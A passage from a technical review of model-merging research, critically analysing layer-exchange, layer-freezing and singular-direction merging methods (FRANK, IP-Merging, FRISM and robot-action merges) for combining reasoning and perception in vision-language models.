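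Scores are available for all eight combinations, so all of them can be used to estimate each block's effect. Four of the models have the early block from RL and four have it from supervised training, with the same mix of middle and late blocks in both groups. For reasoning in OpenMMReasoner, the RL group averages 75.5 and the supervised group 78, so using the early block from RL lowers the score by 2.5 points on average. The figures below were calculated for this report from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

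| Measure and recipe | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, OpenMMReasoner | +1.5 | +4 | 0 |
| Alignment, MMR1 | +4.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
| Alignment, Revisual-R1 | −2.25 | +3.75 | −0.75 |
| Reasoning, OpenMMReasoner | −2.5 | +5 | −1 |
| Reasoning, MMR1 | +9 | −8 | 0 |
| Reasoning, Revisual-R1 | +2.25 | +1.25 | +2.25 |
| Vision, OpenMMReasoner | −2.25 | −1.75 | −2.25 |
| Vision, MMR1 | +5 | 0 | −1 |
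| Vision, Revisual-R1 | −1.25 | −1.75 | +1.75 |

The late block had little effect in any recipe. Averaged over the three, it raised alignment and reasoning by only 0.4 points each, even though the layer-skipping results had suggested that reasoning happens mainly in the late third of the layers. The middle block raised alignment by about 4 points in two recipes and barely changed it in the other. Its effect on reasoning ranged from +5 to −8 points.

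The results don't suggest a consistent benefit from taking the middle and late blocks from the same model. If these blocks helped only when they came from the same model, they would show a positive interaction. Averaged over both versions of the early block, the interaction for reasoning is +3 points in OpenMMReasoner, +3 in MMR1 and −1.5 in Revisual-R1. For alignment, it is −1, −1 and +1.5, in the same order.

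The results fit better with the claim that RL did not generally improve vision. All three blocks lowered the vision score in OpenMMReasoner, and most of the effects elsewhere are small. The exception is the early block in MMR1, which raised the score by 5 points. It is unclear whether the early block contained only backbone layers. The paper's main text mentions transferring "any architecturally integrated vision encoder and projection layers" along with the selected layers, but its appendix describes leaving all other components unchanged.

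### How precise the scores are

The appendix lists the test sets but not the number of questions used. All 72 scores for the parents and hybrids are whole numbers, although the paper prints them to one decimal place. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so a full run would produce scores in steps of 0.2. Either the group used about 100 questions for each measure or it rounded the results.

A score of 60% has a standard error of about 4.9 points with 100 questions, and would have one of 2.2 points with all 500. The difference between two models' scores is more precise than these figures imply, because both models answer the same questions and many questions are easy or hard for both. In Ji and colleagues' study, two merged models disagreed on about 12% of the MathVista questions. At that rate, the difference between two scores on 100 questions would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

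The average effects are more reliable because each uses eight scores. With 100 questions, their standard error would be about 1.8 points at the same rate of disagreement, and about 3.5 if the models' errors were unrelated. Only two effects in the table, the +9 and −8 for reasoning in MMR1, are more than twice the larger standard error. The middle block's effects on alignment may be real, but they are too small to be sure of. According to xirui-li's notes, a GPT model graded the hybrids' answers, which could add some error.

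### A hybrid that outscored both parents

Both of the large effects, and the late block's apparent lack of effect, depend heavily on one result. The MMR1 hybrid that took only its early block from the RL model scored 79 on reasoning, while its parents scored 60 and 62. If it had scored 61, the early block's average effect would have been +4.5 rather than +9, the middle block's −3.5 rather than −8, and the late block's +4.5 rather than zero.

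Chance is not a convincing explanation for the lead of 17 to 19 points, which is nearly three standard errors even with 100 questions and independent errors, though it is also the most extreme result in a large table. The hybrid with early and late blocks from RL scored 72, so the early block seems to have a real effect when the middle block comes from the supervised model. With the RL middle block, the early block added 8 points in one case and only 1 in the other. The blocks therefore interact strongly, and the 19-point gain from the early layers applies to only one combination.

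The exchange may also have improved the model's results without improving its ability to reason. Supervised training raised the text reasoning score from 63 to 78 in OpenMMReasoner and to 81 in Revisual-R1, but lowered it to 60 in MMR1. These scores may underestimate the mathematical skill of MMR1's models if their answers often ran past a length limit or ended in a form that the grader rejected. In that case, the exchange might only have made the model finish its answers. Li and colleagues could check this by counting unfinished answers in the hybrid and its parents.

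### Freezing layers during training

To test whether the changes in particular layers are necessary, Li and colleagues repeated the RL stage with one third of the layers frozen.

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| RL, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| RL, early frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
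| RL, middle frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| RL, late frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

The group writes that freezing the late layers "eliminates improvements in both fine-grained and benchmark metrics", but the table contradicts this. With the late layers frozen, reasoning reached 34, the same as with nothing frozen. Alignment reached 27, keeping 6 of the 8 points gained, and MathVista kept 1.4 of its 1.6 points. Ordinary RL had made the model worse on MathVision, so there was no improvement to eliminate. MathVerse lost its 0.8-point gain, but this happened in all three frozen runs, and the score fell furthest with the early layers frozen.

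Freezing the middle layers gave the highest reasoning score in the table and left alignment unchanged, but it lowered the vision score by 8 points and removed the gain on MathVista. If these scores are reliable, RL could improve reasoning with any one third of the network frozen. They don't show which layers produce the improvement in an ordinary RL run, because training may use the remaining layers differently when some are frozen. The hybrids instead remove changes from a finished model, so the other layers can't adjust to compensate.

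These runs are also hard to compare with the hybrids. In the hybrid table, OpenMMReasoner's supervised model scores 78 on reasoning, but here the supervised model scores 26. The model card for AIcell's *Frankenstein-IN*, which reproduces the freezing results, lists the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the starting model, although according to the code notes all experiments used the 7B version. The 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B has 28, and the paper does not give the boundaries of the thirds.

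Li and colleagues also trained on a small scale, with a batch size of 1 and answers limited to 2,048 tokens, while *OpenMMReasoner* (2026) lists a maximum length of 32,792 for the original RL stage. Li and colleagues report one run for each condition. With 100 test questions, the difference between 26 and 34 would be only slightly larger than its standard error if the two models' errors were unrelated. So the experiment can't reliably show which layers the gain depends on.

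### Exchanging layers between languages

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, applied block exchange to text-only models, with better-matched parents and many more test runs. Open reasoning models usually reason in English, even when the question is in another language, and forcing them to reason in the question's language tends to lower accuracy. Lasbordes and colleagues wanted to know how much of that loss remains when models that reason in English and models that reason in the question's language have the same training, and whether layers from an English model could repair it.

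Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, on English problems with long derivations produced an English specialist. Fine-tuning it on machine translations of the same material into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili produced five native specialists, each of which reasons in its own language. A pivoted specialist was also trained for each of the five languages, using questions and answers in that language and derivations in English. Every specialist trained on about 10 to 11 billion tokens with identical settings. On five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, the pivoted specialists led by only 1.9 to 3.5 points on average.

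To choose which layers to exchange, the group compared the six specialists' weight changes layer by layer. The average cosine between them was low at both ends of the network, rose sharply between layers 9 and 13, and stayed at about 0.6 from layer 13 to layer 22. That is very high for vectors with this many entries. The group reports that a single shared direction accounts for 65% to 74% of the combined changes in those layers. This is largely the same finding, since six vectors of equal magnitude with cosines of 0.6 would give 67%.

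Lasbordes and colleagues interpret the middle layers as a reasoning core that is largely independent of language. But high agreement between the specialists' weight changes does not make these layers interchangeable. Two changes of equal length with a cosine of 0.6 still differ by 89% of that length. Exchanging layers therefore replaces much of a specialist's change, and any benefit must come from the differences between the specialists.

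### What each window changes

The group then copied ten consecutive layers at a time from the English specialist into the French one, at seven positions from the bottom of the network to the top. For each hybrid, they measured accuracy and used a language-identification program to find the share of derivations in French.

Exchanging early layers alone left the output in French but improved accuracy only slightly. Accuracy rose substantially only when the window included middle layers. Almost every derivation stayed in French as long as the window ended by layer 22. When the window extended further, the share of French fell sharply and the model reasoned in English. Exchanging layers 13 to 22 produced the accuracy gain without changing the language.

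Accuracy alone was not enough to make the choice. A French model that switches to English may well score higher, as pivoted models do, but that would not show which layers improve reasoning in French. The language check detects this switch. The vision-language merges have no equivalent check on whether a gain comes from longer answers or a different format.

The next table gives average accuracy over the five tests. The group used layers 13 to 22 for every language except Chinese.

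| Language | Native | With English middle layers | Pivoted | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 89% |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 83% |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 | More than all |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 27% |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 60% |

The percentages sound large because the gaps are small. In French, 89% is 2.4 points. The group ran each test ten times with random sampling, and the AIME competition problems 30 times. The reported spread implies a standard error of about 0.4 points for the difference between the native and exchanged models, so the French gain is far larger than run-to-run variation would explain. The Chinese gain of 0.8 points is about two standard errors. The standard error does not include variation from the choice of test questions or from repeating the training.

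The improvement was smaller on the hardest reasoning problems. On AIME, the exchange closed about half of the gap in French, German and Spanish, and less than a quarter in Swahili. The overall figures are higher partly because of school mathematics and programming, where the exchanged models outscored the pivoted ones in most languages. School mathematics accounted for nearly two fifths of the total gain in French.

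Lasbordes and colleagues chose the window by its accuracy on the same French tests that appear in the table, which gives the French result a slight advantage. They reused that window for German, Spanish and Swahili without a new search. German is the fairer example, and its gain of 2.6 points is at least as large as the French gain. When they repeated the French experiment with another model, SmolLM3-3B, the average rose from 53.6% to 55.0%, compared with 55.5% for the pivoted version.

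### What the matched design gains

The two models that Chen and colleagues merged, LLaVA and Dart, differed in almost everything about their fine-tuning, including subject matter, answer style and whether it included images. Any of these differences could have caused a change in the merged model. The specialists in the language study shared an ancestor, training settings and problems, so exchanging blocks of layers between them tests a much narrower difference.

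As a control, the group also copied layers 13 to 22 into the French model from the Chinese or the German specialist instead of the English one. The average was 72.3% with the Chinese layers and 72.1% with the German ones, no better than the original 72.4%. Both donors had learned to reason from translations of the same data. So the gain from the English layers depended on something particular to the English specialist, not merely on combining two reasoning models or disturbing the middle layers.

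Lasbordes and colleagues think that this is a better reasoning core because the original model's middle layers already work with representations close to English. The English specialist was also the only one trained on untranslated text. The group translated the derivations in chunks of about 2,000 tokens, which made them somewhat less coherent, and acknowledges that translation errors mainly harm the native specialists. Training an English specialist on text translated into French and back would help separate the effect of the language from that of clean data.

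Another advantage is that each answer can be scored for both correctness and language, so the same questions can show that a set of layers affects one without the other. Chen and colleagues had to use different questions for perception and reasoning. However, language is much easier to separate from correctness than perception is, because a model can reason well in the wrong language but can't solve a geometry problem after misreading the diagram.

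In this study, understanding the question is a rough parallel to perception. Lasbordes and colleagues gave each native specialist the same tests in English, while it continued to reason in its own language. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 to 1.4 points for the three European languages, 3.7 for Chinese and 5.5 for Swahili. They did not repeat this with the exchanged models, so it is unclear whether the new middle layers also changed how well the model understands a question.

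A similarly matched experiment on vision could train two copies of one vision-language model on the same geometry problems, giving one copy the diagrams as images and the other written descriptions of them. Exchanging blocks of layers between the copies would come closer to isolating perception than merging with a mathematics model does.

### Why the middle layers

Lasbordes and colleagues found the useful layers in the middle of the network, while Chen and colleagues emphasise later layers and Li and colleagues emphasise middle and late ones. These findings differ partly because the studies defined success differently. Lasbordes and colleagues required the hybrid to keep reasoning in its own language. Hybrids with late layers from the English specialist failed this requirement, so the study excluded those layers whether or not they would have improved the reasoning. The supervised and RL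 models do not differ in language, so no similar requirement rules out their late layers.

The methods also differ in what they measure, since skipping or disabling layers shows which ones the finished model needs, while exchanging or restoring them shows where the differences between the parent models matter. The average effects for Li and colleagues' late block suggest that late layers can be essential and still contribute nothing to the gain.

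Layer ranges with different labels, such as "late" and "middle", also overlap considerably. Chen and colleagues' later layers start at about layer 5 of 32, according to the figure caption, so they include the whole middle. The window that worked for French spans 36% to 64% of the network's depth, and Li and colleagues' middle block spans 36% to 68%. That block had the largest average effect on alignment, but not on text reasoning.

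The right boundary for the exchange can differ even between models with the same architecture. When Lasbordes and colleagues exchanged layers 13 to 22 in the Chinese specialist, about 60% of its derivations switched to English partway through. Stopping the exchange at layer 20 kept them in Chinese.

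## Merges guided by a map of layers or directions

Exchanging layers shows which ones mattered in a finished hybrid. Several groups have instead started from a map of where abilities sit in a model and designed the merge to fit it. If perception sits in early layers and reasoning in later ones, for example, a merge that adds the donor mostly to later layers should beat one that adds it evenly. These groups mainly wanted better models, so the evidence about the maps comes from their ablations, which remove one part of a method and measure how performance changes.

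For a fair test, the guided merge and the merge it is compared with should add the same amount of the donor model and differ only in where they add it. Otherwise the guided merge may perform better because it adds more, or because it adds less and does less damage.

### FRANK: a prior based on attention

Wei and Chen measured the attention from text tokens to image tokens at each layer in vision-language models with 8, 15 and 38 billion parameters. This attention was high in the first few layers and fell towards zero with depth. They conclude that shallow layers handle perception and deep layers handle reasoning, so their method, FRANK, gives the donor more weight in the deep layers.

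The basic rule ignores depth. In each layer, a task vector's coefficient is its share of the total squared length:

vision coefficient = |v|² / (|v|² + |r|²)

Here v and r are the vision and reasoning task vectors in that layer. If v is three times as long as r, the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1. The rule needs no data or tuning.

Wei and Chen derive it by minimising the loss that merging causes in the two parents, assuming that the task vectors are nearly orthogonal. Their bound on each parent's loss grows with the squared distance between the merged layer and that parent's layer. The total squared distance is smallest halfway between the parents, whatever the lengths of the task vectors. Wei and Chen reach the published rule only by later multiplying each parent's term by the squared length of its own task vector, a step they do not explain and that is hard to justify. The rule is probably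 best regarded as a heuristic that favours the model that changed more.

The map enters as a prior, a set of weights that multiply the squared lengths before the shares are worked out. Wei and Chen fit an exponential curve to the attention measured on 1,000 photographs and set

vision weight at layer l = e^(−al) / (sum of e^(−aj) over all layers j)

reasoning weight at layer l = 1 − vision weight at layer l

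where a is the fitted rate of decline. The table gives accuracy in per cent. WeMath is another set of mathematics problems with pictures.

| Model | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3, 8B | 43.9 | 32.6 | 58.4 | 20.1 | 12.3 |
| with FRANK | 48.3 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| NVILA, 15B | 53.2 | 36.2 | 67.6 | 23.2 | 31.1 |
| with FRANK, no depth prior | 58.4 | 41.8 | 52.5 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
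| with FRANK | 61.3 | 49.4 | 55.4 | 37.2 | 32.3 |
| InternVL2.5, 38B | 63.9 | 48.0 | 71.9 | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| with FRANK | 69.2 | 56.8 | 73.1 | 39.7 | 47.0 |

Removing the prior lowered all five scores by 0.9 to 8.5 points in the 15-billion-weight model. At first sight, this is good evidence for the map.

But the prior also changes how much of the donor the merge includes. The vision weights add up to 1 over the whole network, so in a 48-layer model they average about 0.02, against 0.98 for reasoning. Even in the first layer, the vision weight stays below one half unless attention more than halves from each layer to the next. As printed, the prior therefore reduces the share of visual training in every layer, most of all in the deep ones. If the two task vectors were equally long, a typical layer would keep only about 2% of its visual training. That is hard to reconcile with how well the merged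 model still recognises objects, so either the visual task vectors are much longer or the code scales the weights differently.

In either case, the ablation does not isolate depth. A much better control would be a reversed prior that gives the donor more weight in the early layers but the same weight overall. Wei and Chen do not report one. They tried other schedules on MMMU. A linear decline scored 59.6% and an exponential schedule with a rate of 0.3 scored 59.1%, both a little above the 58.4% without a prior. An exponential rate of 0.5 scored 56.3%, so a merge can follow the map and do worse than one that ignores depth. On 900 questions, the fitted prior's lead of 2.9 points over no prior is 26 more correct answers.

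Varying the coefficients by layer without the prior also added little. MetaGPT, an earlier method that sets one coefficient per model from the size of its weight change, scored 57.9% on the same pair of models. Fixed coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used in their LLaVA merges, scored 53.6%.

The map also predicts that the prior should protect perception. Wei and Chen tested this on MME, a benchmark that includes ten perception tests. NVILA averaged 88.2 on those ten before merging, 81.6 after the merge without the prior and 82.5 after the merge with it, so the prior recovered less than one of the 6.6 points lost. Adding the prior raised the score for reading text from 75.0 to 85.0. But the score for judging the position of objects, which was 86.7 before merging, fell to 68.3 without the prior and 60.0 with it. Wei and Chen describe the remaining losses as very slight,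 which doesn't fit the score for position.

MathVista scores fell by 7.7 points in the smallest model and 12.2 in the middle one. Wei and Chen attribute this to the limited capacity of smaller models. The merge also changed how the model answers. Across the 900 MMMU questions, NVILA never wrote "Wait", while the merged model wrote it 20,125 times, about 22 times per answer. Long deliberation may well help with college-level questions but interfere with reading charts. MathVista scores fell even further without the prior, so the depth schedule probably didn't cause the loss.

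Another experiment conflicts more directly with the idea that reasoning belongs in deep layers. *L2V-CoT* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged and adds a text model's internal reasoning states to those of Qwen2-VL-7B, one layer at a time. Reasoning improved at every layer tried, including early ones. Perception tasks sometimes got worse after early injection and did better with deeper injection. The perception results fit FRANK's map, but the reasoning results do not.

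### Splitting a weight change into directions

FRANK treats a layer's weight change as a unit. The other methods divide it further with the singular value decomposition introduced earlier. Written out, it turns the change to a weight matrix into a sum of pieces:

change = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a vector of length 1 that gives a direction in the matrix's input, and each u is a vector of length 1 that gives a direction in its output. A piece multiplies the input's component along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. If σ is 3 and the input has a component of 2 along v, the piece adds 6 along u.

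The v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's, so the squared singular values add up to the squared length of the whole change. The pieces are numbered from largest to smallest, and the calculation uses no information about tasks.

### IP-Merging: choosing matrices that agree

Hu and colleagues propose IP-Merging to fix the failed merge described earlier. They assume that a weight matrix serves mathematical reasoning if visual training and mathematical training changed it in similar ways. They describe the method as selecting layers, but it selects individual weight matrices.

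It decomposes both task vectors at that matrix, takes the strongest input direction of each, and computes the cosine between the two. If the cosine is below a threshold, the vision-language model keeps its own weights there. If it is above, the method multiplies the donor's change by

sum of the visual change's singular values / sum of the donor change's singular values

so that neither change swamps the other. It then projects the donor's change onto the input directions of the visual change, with more weight on directions where the two models agree, and adds the result to the vision-language model. The visual training stays in place at full strength. (The printed projection can't be quite what the group ran. Its weights add up to 1 over all the directions and enter the formula squared. With thousands of directions, that would shrink the donor's change to almost nothing.)

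The main test merged LLaVA-1.5-7B with ToRA-Code-7B, a text model that solves mathematics problems partly by writing programs. The plain merge had lowered accuracy on MathVerse from 11.3% to 9.8%. Hu and colleagues reached 13.4% by merging only the selected matrices and 15.3% with the complete method. The selected matrices held less than 10% of the model's weights. Most were MLP matrices in layers 17 to 31, with a few matrices in layers 3 and 4. That agrees with the late-layer map, and Hu and colleagues cite *Bring Reason to Vision* in support.

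The rise from 9.8% to 13.4% is weaker evidence for the similarity measure than it looks. The plain merge appears to multiply both task vectors by the same coefficient, so it also weakened the visual training, which the selective merge left intact. And any rule that leaves nine tenths of the weights unchanged will do less damage than changing them all. Showing that the similarity measure helped would require comparing it with many random selections of the same number of matrices, a control that Hu and colleagues do not report.

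Their ablation on MathVista does switch selection on and off:

| Selection | Rescaling | Projection | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no merge | | | 25.2 |
| Yes | No | No | 25.8 |
| No | Yes | No | 26.2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 26.3 |
| No | No | Yes | 25.6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 26.3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 26.7 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 28.2 |

Using the map to select which matrices to merge raises accuracy by 0.1 points when added to rescaling, 0.7 when added to projection and 1.5 when added to both. On 1,000 questions, that is 1 to 15 more correct answers. Merging every matrix with rescaling and projection gives half of the full gain without any map.

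The threshold made little difference on MathVerse, where Hu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and the merged LLaVA model's accuracy stayed between 14.4% and 15.3%. Raising the threshold can only remove matrices from the merge, so the matrices removed over this range contributed little. Either a few matrices produce nearly all of the gain, or even a small change is enough to alter how LLaVA answers. In the group's example, LLaVA guessed the answer to a geometry problem without any working, while the merged model wrote out its steps, which suggests the second explanation.

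The gains also don't look much like an improvement in reasoning alone. In LLaVA, accuracy on MathVista's geometry problems fell slightly, from 22.1% to 21.6%, while accuracy on general visual questions rose from 37.4% to 40.8%. On MathVerse, accuracy rose by 5.9 points on the vision-only version and 3.6 on the text-dominant version. The merge with Qwen2-VL fits the map better on MathVista, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points on word problems with pictures and 8.1 on geometry, but fell by 1.2 on general visual questions. On MathVerse, though, its largest gain was again on the vision-only version.

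### Similar directions, near-zero cosines

Wei and Chen found near-zero cosines, while Hu and colleagues found matrices where the two kinds of training agree strongly. The studies used different models, but both results could hold in the same model because the cosines measure different things.

Wei and Chen turn a layer's entire change into one long vector. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum over every pair of pieces, one from each model:

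σ × σ′ × (u · u′) × (v · v′)

The symbols with a prime belong to the second model. A pair contributes much only if both pieces are strong and agree in both their input and output directions. Hu and colleagues look only at the input directions of the strongest pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this pair has a cosine of 0.6 on both the input and output sides, and that the strongest piece accounts for 5% of the squared length of each change. The pair then adds only 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 to the overall cosine, or almost nothing if the output directions are unrelated.

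An agreement of 0.4 between two directions with 4,096 entries is still far beyond chance, where the standard deviation would be about 0.016, but mathematics is only one possible cause. During training, each example changes a weight matrix by the product of an output-side vector and the matrix's input. Inputs to the same matrix often share a large component, whatever the text is about, so two fine-tuning runs on unrelated data could have similar strongest input directions. The LLaVA task vector is measured from Llama 2, so it also includes the chat training of Vicuna, on which LLaVA was built, and this could add to the similarity.

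Hu and colleagues offer some evidence that mathematics matters. Their rule selected a larger share of matrices in Table-LLaVA, a version of LLaVA trained further on reasoning about tables. A comparison with a donor trained on poetry or translation would be useful, because if that donor agreed with LLaVA in the same late MLPs, the measure would not be specific to mathematics.

### What random choices achieve elsewhere

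Work on other kinds of merging suggests that a random control could change the conclusion. *Change Partners at Every Layer* (2026) is about merging many specialised models into a few, which requires deciding which ones to merge together. Drawing new groups at random for every weight matrix gave higher average accuracy than FlexMerge, which groups similar specialists, in all 24 configurations tested. So similarity between models can be a poor guide to where merging works.

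A related problem is selecting the specialist each input needs from a merged model's internal states at a few layers. *Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence* (2026) compares five layers chosen by a score with five chosen at random. The layers chosen by score performed better in all six configurations with smaller image classifiers, but not consistently with a larger one.

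Late MLP layers may also be easier to merge in general. *RegMean++* (2025) merged image classifiers using only the early, middle or deep layers. Using only the middle or only the deep layers kept more than 90% of the accuracy of merging all layers, and merging MLPs worked better than merging attention. If late MLPs merge well even in models that only label images, a good result from merging them in LLaVA is not specific evidence about reasoning. The random draws for IP-Merging should therefore match its selection in depth and matrix type, to separate the effect of similarity from that of position.

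### FRISM: a gate for every direction

Huang and colleagues presented FRISM at ICML 2026. They argue that the same layer can both improve reasoning and harm vision, so using one coefficient for the whole layer means trading better reasoning against worse vision. As a first check, they scaled individual singular directions from a reasoning donor to comparable sizes and added them separately to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on R1-OneVision, a benchmark of reasoning problems with pictures, peaked at different coefficients for different directions.

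FRISM keeps the vision-language model's weights and adds a filtered version of the donor's change:

merged = vision-language model + c × Σ gᵢσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The overall coefficient c is 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. Each gate g lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. Training changes only the gates and takes half an hour on one processor. The 7-billion-parameter model has about 530,000 gates.

Two terms control the training. The first penalises the merged model when its word probabilities differ from the original model's on VizWiz, a set of photographs with everyday questions from blind people. On its own, this term would close every gate. The second term rewards the total squared size of the donor directions that the gates let through.

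The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks of reasoning with pictures, including the group's own runs of IP-Merging at its best threshold.

| Vision-language model | Donor | No merge | IP-Merging | FRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SmallThinker-3B | 33.2 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OpenThinker3-7B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
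| ThinkLite-VL-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.7 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.2 | 52.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | QwQ-32B | 57.3 | 56.9 | 59.7 |

FRISM gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points, and its average on three perception benchmarks changed by at most 0.3 points. On ChartQA, a test of chart reading, FRISM lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 86.2% to 84.6%, while a plain merge with the same donor lowered it to 72.9%.

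IP-Merging hardly helped in these runs, although it had raised Qwen2-VL's MathVista score by 4.8 points in Hu and colleagues' own study. Huang and colleagues may have tuned this competing method less carefully than Hu's group did. They also found a weakness in its rescaling step, which assumes that visual training changed a matrix less than reasoning training did. When the opposite is true, the step enlarges the donor's change, and with OpenThinker3 the merged model collapsed at low thresholds. They also gave every model a step-by-step prompt, which may have left little to gain from a merge that mainly teaches a model to write out its steps.

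Two ablations compare units of merging. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the separate gates with a single gate per layer gave an average of 47.9%, only 0.5 points above no merge, while the full method gained 2.0. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the group replaced the singular directions with pieces made by random masks over the donor's weights:

| Version | MathVista | MMStar | R1-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.5 | 40.5 | 28.0 |
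| FRISM with random pieces | 41.3 | 41.9 | 27.8 |
| FRISM with singular directions | 45.0 | 43.4 | 28.9 |

The random mask is a kind of control that the other methods lack, and the comparison favours singular directions on all three benchmarks. An equal number of random directions would be a closer match, because a random mask produces scattered entries instead of directions. Huang and colleagues also leave FRANK out of their comparisons, so they don't test a map of directions against a map of depth.

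### What the gates measure

Huang and colleagues describe FRISM as finding the directions that carry reasoning, but they train its gates without any reasoning problems. Because labelled reasoning data with images are scarce, they use the size of the donor's update as a proxy for reasoning, arguing that a larger update brings the merged model closer to the donor.

Their own analysis shows what this selects. They assume that the directions affect the image answers independently. Each direction then adds to the training loss

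½ × g² × (h − 2ασ²)

leaving out the overall coefficient. Here h measures how strongly the direction disturbs the image answers, and α is the weight on the reward for size. A gate should open when the bracket is negative and close when it is positive. Huang and colleagues infer that large directions, which they treat as significant for reasoning, tend to get through. But h grows with σ² as well, because a direction twice as strong disturbs the answers four times as much on this measure. Writing h as kσ², where k is the disturbance caused by a direction of unit strength, turns the bracket into σ²(k − 2α). Its sign depends only on k. So under these assumptions, the size of a direction affects how quickly its gate moves, but not whether the gate ends up open or closed.

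The open gates thus mark the parts of the donor that barely affect answers to questions about everyday photographs. Some of these parts may hold mathematical skill, and others may hold habits that appear only in long derivations, which the VizWiz questions would rarely require. The merged version of the 32-billion-weight model wrote "Re-examine" 122 times on MathVision, compared with 9 times for the original, so at least some of what the gates let through affects the style of an answer.

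The improvement on reasoning benchmarks is more convincing because the gates were not trained on them. It shows that a merge can include a useful part of the donor if it leaves out the directions that disturb image answers. Calling the remaining directions reasoning directions would require removing them from the donor and checking whether its performance on mathematics drops more than after removing an equal amount of the rest. Huang and colleagues do not report this test.

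### Separating robot action from language

In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) used the same decomposition but measured both abilities while setting the coefficients. They worked with robot-control models, built by fine-tuning the vision-language model PaliGemma-3B on demonstrations of robot movements. PaliGemma lost most of its ability to answer questions during that training. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the original model scored 53.8% and its robot version π0.5 scored 8.2%.

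The task vector here runs from PaliGemma to the robot model. Aissi and colleagues gave each singular direction a coefficient between 0 and 1, so that all zeros restore PaliGemma and all ones restore the robot model. They trained the coefficients on 5,000 examples of robot actions and 5,000 image captions, with penalties for straying from PaliGemma's language or from the robot model's actions. For comparison, they trained one coefficient per layer with the same objective. (In their count, a layer is a single weight matrix, of which there are 602.)

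The table gives success rates in simulated tasks in the first three columns and accuracy in the last, all in per cent.

| Model | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.8 |
| π0.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 | 8.2 |
| One coefficient per layer | 6.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 38.2 |
| One coefficient per direction | 89.3 | 88.1 | 93.3 | 48.7 |

The figures for the two merges are averages over ten runs. A per-layer setting that works for manipulation did exist, since a coefficient of 1 in every layer would have recovered the full robot model, but the per-layer merge did not find a setting that works for both abilities. The per-direction merge did, though it scored lower on questions about the state of objects in a robot's surroundings, at 32.3% against 43.4% for the per-layer merge.

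Unexpectedly, the learned coefficients for π0.5 averaged zero over the 200 strongest directions, then rose to about 0.8 near the 1,050th. Those for the other robot model, π0-FAST, followed a similar curve, starting at about 0.1 and levelling off at 0.65 to 0.7. So the merged π0.5 manipulates objects nearly as well as the original without the largest changes that robot training made. Those changes seem to account for much of the damage to language, while the information needed for action lies in many weaker directions. The merged weights also stayed much closer to those of the robot model (cosine similarity of about 0.97 to 0.98) than to those of PaliGemma (0.83 to 0.93).

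Aissi and colleagues then limited the merge to the strongest directions in each matrix. With 16 or fewer, the robot never succeeded. It succeeded 64% of the time with 256 and needed at least 1,024 to pass 90%. Caption quality levelled off at 16. The group infers that a few dominant directions are enough to recover language. A simpler explanation is that any direction left out of the merge reverts to PaliGemma, so a merge with few directions is mostly PaliGemma and should be able to write captions anyway.

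The two experiments also show that more than one set of directions can support action. The unrestricted merge reached about 90% success with coefficients of zero for the strongest 200 directions. The restricted merge reached 64% using only the strongest 256, so it must have relied largely on directions that the unrestricted merge did not use. Learned coefficients therefore describe one workable solution, and a different constraint can produce another.

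They also suggest that a direction's size is not a reliable guide to its importance. Here, the strongest directions were the ones to discard, but in Ji and colleagues' merge with Qwen3-VL-8B, described earlier, keeping only the strongest component of each of the donor's changes was enough to raise the MathVista score by six points.

Some of the per-direction merge's advantage over the per-layer merge may come from having more coefficients to adjust, about 380,000 compared with 602. Aissi and colleagues did not test an equal number of random directions. Action is also easier to separate from language than reasoning is from perception, because a robot's movement and a caption are different outputs that the group could train and score separately.

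### Whether a layer is the right unit

Together, the two comparisons with per-layer coefficients make a good case that a whole layer is too coarse a unit for merging models like these. Each matrix contains both changes worth keeping and changes worth discarding, and a single coefficient scales them all equally. In the robot models, even an individual matrix is too coarse a unit, so dividing the network into attention modules and MLPs would not solve the problem. Layers can still work as units when the parents differ in only one respect, as in the exchange between English and French reasoning models.

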